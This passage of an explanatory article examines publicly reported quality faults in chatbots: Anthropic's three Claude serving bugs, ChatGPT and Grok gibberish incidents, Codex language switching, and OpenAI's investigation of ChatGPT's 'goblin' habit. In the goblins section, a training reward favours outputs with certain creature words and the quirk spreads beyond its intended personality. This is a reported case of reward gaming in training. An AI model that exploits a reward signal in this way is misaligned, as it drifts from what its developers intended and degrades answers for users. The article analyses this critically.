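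These are shares of bug reports, not of answers. More than half of the 664 bugs were crashes, which are much easier to notice than a slightly worse answer, so less noticeable faults are probably underreported.

### Three faults in Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is the most detailed public account of such faults in a commercial chatbot. Users began complaining about Claude's answers in early August 2025, and Anthropic eventually found three separate causes.

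| Fault | Models and dates |
|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Sonnet 4, from 5 August; fix deployed from 4 September |
| A misconfiguration made rare tokens probable | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September |
| A compiler bug disturbed the choice of the most probable tokens | Haiku 3.5, from 25 or 26 August to 4 September; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |

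The misconfiguration produced the clearest errors. Some answers to English questions had Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The misconfiguration was part of a change meant to speed up Anthropic's servers with TPUs, Google's machine learning chips. Anthropic removed the change on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters.

The diagnosis is plausible because the symptom is specific and appeared when Anthropic made the change. But Anthropic didn't publish the faulty setting or the share of answers affected, and it didn't explain why the Opus models recovered five days before the rollback.

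### Tracing the compiler bug

The third fault took longer to isolate because an earlier workaround had hidden it. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. They added the workaround and later traced the error to rounding. The model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, moved some operations to a more precise 32-bit format.

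For example, suppose the highest probability is 0.4012 in the precise format, which rounds to 0.4004 in the 16-bit one. If one operation sets the cutoff at 0.4012 and another compares the rounded value with it, the most probable token falls below the cutoff and is removed.

In late August 2025, Anthropic deployed new sampling code that fixed the rounding problem and removed the workaround. This exposed a second bug, in the fast, approximate top-k operation that the engine used to find the most probable tokens. The approximation should have made errors, if any, only among the least probable of these tokens, but with certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results.

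The fault also depended on which operations ran before and after it and on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic's engineers eventually wrote a short program that reproduced the error on TPUs but gave correct results on ordinary processors. They then switched to exact selection, which had become fast enough to use.

That program is stronger evidence than the timing of a rollback, because it isolates the faulty operation from Claude's training and from anything a user typed, but it doesn't show which complaints the bug caused. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Haiku 3.5. For Opus 3, it had only user reports consistent with the bug. It could not reproduce the problem on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the code there as a precaution. Anthropic had earlier listed Sonnet 4 as affected, along with Haiku 3.5, in *Model output quality*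 (2025), its public status record of the incident, but it became less confident about Sonnet 4 as it investigated further.

### Why evaluations missed the faults

Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety tests and tries a change on a small group of users before deploying it, but these checks didn't reveal the problem. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A stray Thai word in a solution, for example, doesn't change the score on a benchmark that checks only the final number.

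Rare faults are also hard to distinguish from chance variation in test scores. The routing error at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. If all of those requests had failed, a model that normally scores 80% on a test would have lost 0.64 points. On a 1,000-question test, chance alone typically moves such a score by about 1.3 points.

A routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers raised the share of misrouted requests to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Some of them were affected much more than others because once a request went to the wrong server, the user's later requests were likely to go there too. Users were more likely to notice the problem because they sent so many requests.

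The complaints were hard to interpret because the three faults had different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

Anthropic's main remedy is more sensitive evaluations, which it will also run continuously on the live service. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, who criticized Anthropic because it seemed to lack unit tests. Unit tests check one component against known correct results, so they avoid the noise of a benchmark. Hearn has a good point, since selecting the top tokens has a definite right answer. But a unit test would have caught this bug only if it had used one of the batch sizes and configurations that triggered it.

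### Shorter explanations from OpenAI and xAI

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began answering ordinary questions with invented words and incomplete sentences, as Inquirer's *ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024) reported. About seven and a half hours after acknowledging the problem, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT was working normally. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes the gibberish to an optimisation. Inference kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on graphics chips, gave wrong results in certain hardware configurations.

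OpenAI also said, more simply, that the model chose "slightly wrong numbers" for its tokens. Neighbouring numbers in a vocabulary can stand for unrelated tokens, so a small error in a token's number could produce nonsense. Kernels could also have calculated the wrong probabilities, and OpenAI's statement doesn't make clear which happened.

This explanation identifies a component and a condition, and ChatGPT's recovery after the fix supports it. The evidence is still weaker than that for Anthropic's compiler bug, because OpenAI published no program that reproduces the error. OpenAI also did not report the configurations or the share of answers affected.

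The public knows much less about the gibberish from Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Reports began on 19 August 2026 and mostly concerned Grok Lite on the web. According to Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time*, which summarises reporting by TechCrunch, one user asked for a PDF and got a reply beginning "match it without and your they and two for planets". TecnoAndroid's *Grok impazzisce sul web* adds that answers often started sensibly before becoming incoherent, and that the reports had stopped by that Friday.

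The only public explanation was a reply on X that called the output a "rare temporary generation glitch" and pointed to a status page showing no incidents. The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) presents the reply as a company statement. But Gizmodo attributes it to the official Grok account, which was answering a user, and warns against asking a chatbot why it is malfunctioning. TecnoAndroid also attributes the reply to the bot, and found that xAI had released no technical details.

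The weak explanation then appeared in a public database of AI incidents, where the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026) states that xAI acknowledged a temporary bug. The summary makes the diagnosis look better supported than it is, because the news reports trace it to a single reply that may have come from the malfunctioning chatbot.

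A serving fault is a reasonable guess, because the gibberish started suddenly, seemed limited to one version of the product and soon stopped. TechCrunch could not reproduce it, but that is weak evidence against a serving fault, since Anthropic's compiler bug was also intermittent. Without more data, nobody outside xAI can tell whether the cause was wrong arithmetic, a bad sampling setting or something else.

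### Similar symptoms from different causes

It is hard to tell from the output alone which part of a system failed. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex sometimes changed language mid-sentence, in one case from English to Korean. Anthropic's misconfiguration produced a similar symptom, but the cause here was a bug in constrained sampling, which restricts the model to tokens that fit a required format. The bug produced token sequences unlike those the model had learned from.

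Codex's developers estimate that this affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. They began investigating because of public complaints, although their main product statistics showed no problem. A new feedback tool let them trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that ran it. They found several smaller problems, but no single one that explained all the complaints.

DeepSeek released a new version of its model, V3.1-Terminus, to address mixed Chinese and English text and "occasional abnormal characters". This suggests a problem in the model itself, although the release note doesn't give a cause. Under-trained tokens can produce strange characters even when the serving software works correctly.

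Repetition can also come from the application that decides what text the model sees. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, describes a change to Claude Code that was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug caused the deletion to repeat on every later turn, which made Claude seem "forgetful and repetitive". Anthropic found that its inference layer was unaffected, so both the model and the inference engine were working normally.

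### ChatGPT's goblins

A fault in training can produce an odd habit while the text stays coherent. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why ChatGPT increasingly used goblins and other creatures as metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The habit became even more common with GPT-5.4.

The first clue was an optional personality called Nerdy, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses contained about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. This was not necessarily due to a training fault, because ChatGPT was instructed to use playful language with this personality.

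OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of datasets. The smallest sample that gives this percentage is 16 of 21 datasets. If each dataset were equally likely to go either way, at least 16 of 21 would favour these outputs about 1.3% of the time. Chance is a somewhat more plausible explanation than that figure implies, because OpenAI focused on this reward after it stood out from the others.

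The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but as training went on, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred to those samples, and suggests that developers then reinforced it by reusing the model's outputs as training examples. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also overused.

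This is good evidence that the reward contributed. It draws on several kinds of data and includes a plausible mechanism, but OpenAI doesn't report the most direct test, training the same model with and without the reward. Mentions fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but that personality's responses contained two thirds of the mentions, so retiring it would have lowered the total whatever the cause. GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause, used the words more than GPT-5.4 did even without the personality.

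The goblins also required a different remedy from a serving fault. Anthropic could restore Claude by changing its server software, but the goblins would appear even if the serving software worked correctly. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data for later models. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, it could only add an instruction not to mention the creatures.

### What companies disclose

Incident reports cover conditions that are hard to recreate in a laboratory, such as millions of users and several kinds of hardware. A rollback is also a rough experiment, because it changes the software but not the model. But only the company has the logs, and it decides what to publish. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, OpenAI published its explanation days after posting the instruction about goblins on a public website. If no one had noticed that instruction, OpenAI might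 not have published the explanation when it did.

Companies also have an interest in which explanation people believe. Anthropic states that it never lowers quality to cope with demand. Its account of the three bugs is consistent with that, but users can't verify it. Counting published incidents wouldn't compare companies fairly either, because those that explain their faults would look the least reliable.

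The number of complaints is a poor measure of how common a fault is, because it also depends on traffic. A service that gives 100 million answers a day with a fault in one of every 100,000 produces 1,000 bad answers daily. So does a service that gives 1 million answers a day with a fault in one of every 1,000. The Codex bug is the only case of nonsense described here that came with a public estimate of how often it occurred. Outsiders could look for such faults by sending a chatbot the same prompts every day, but at the Codex rate they would need an average of at least 400 sessions to see one failure.
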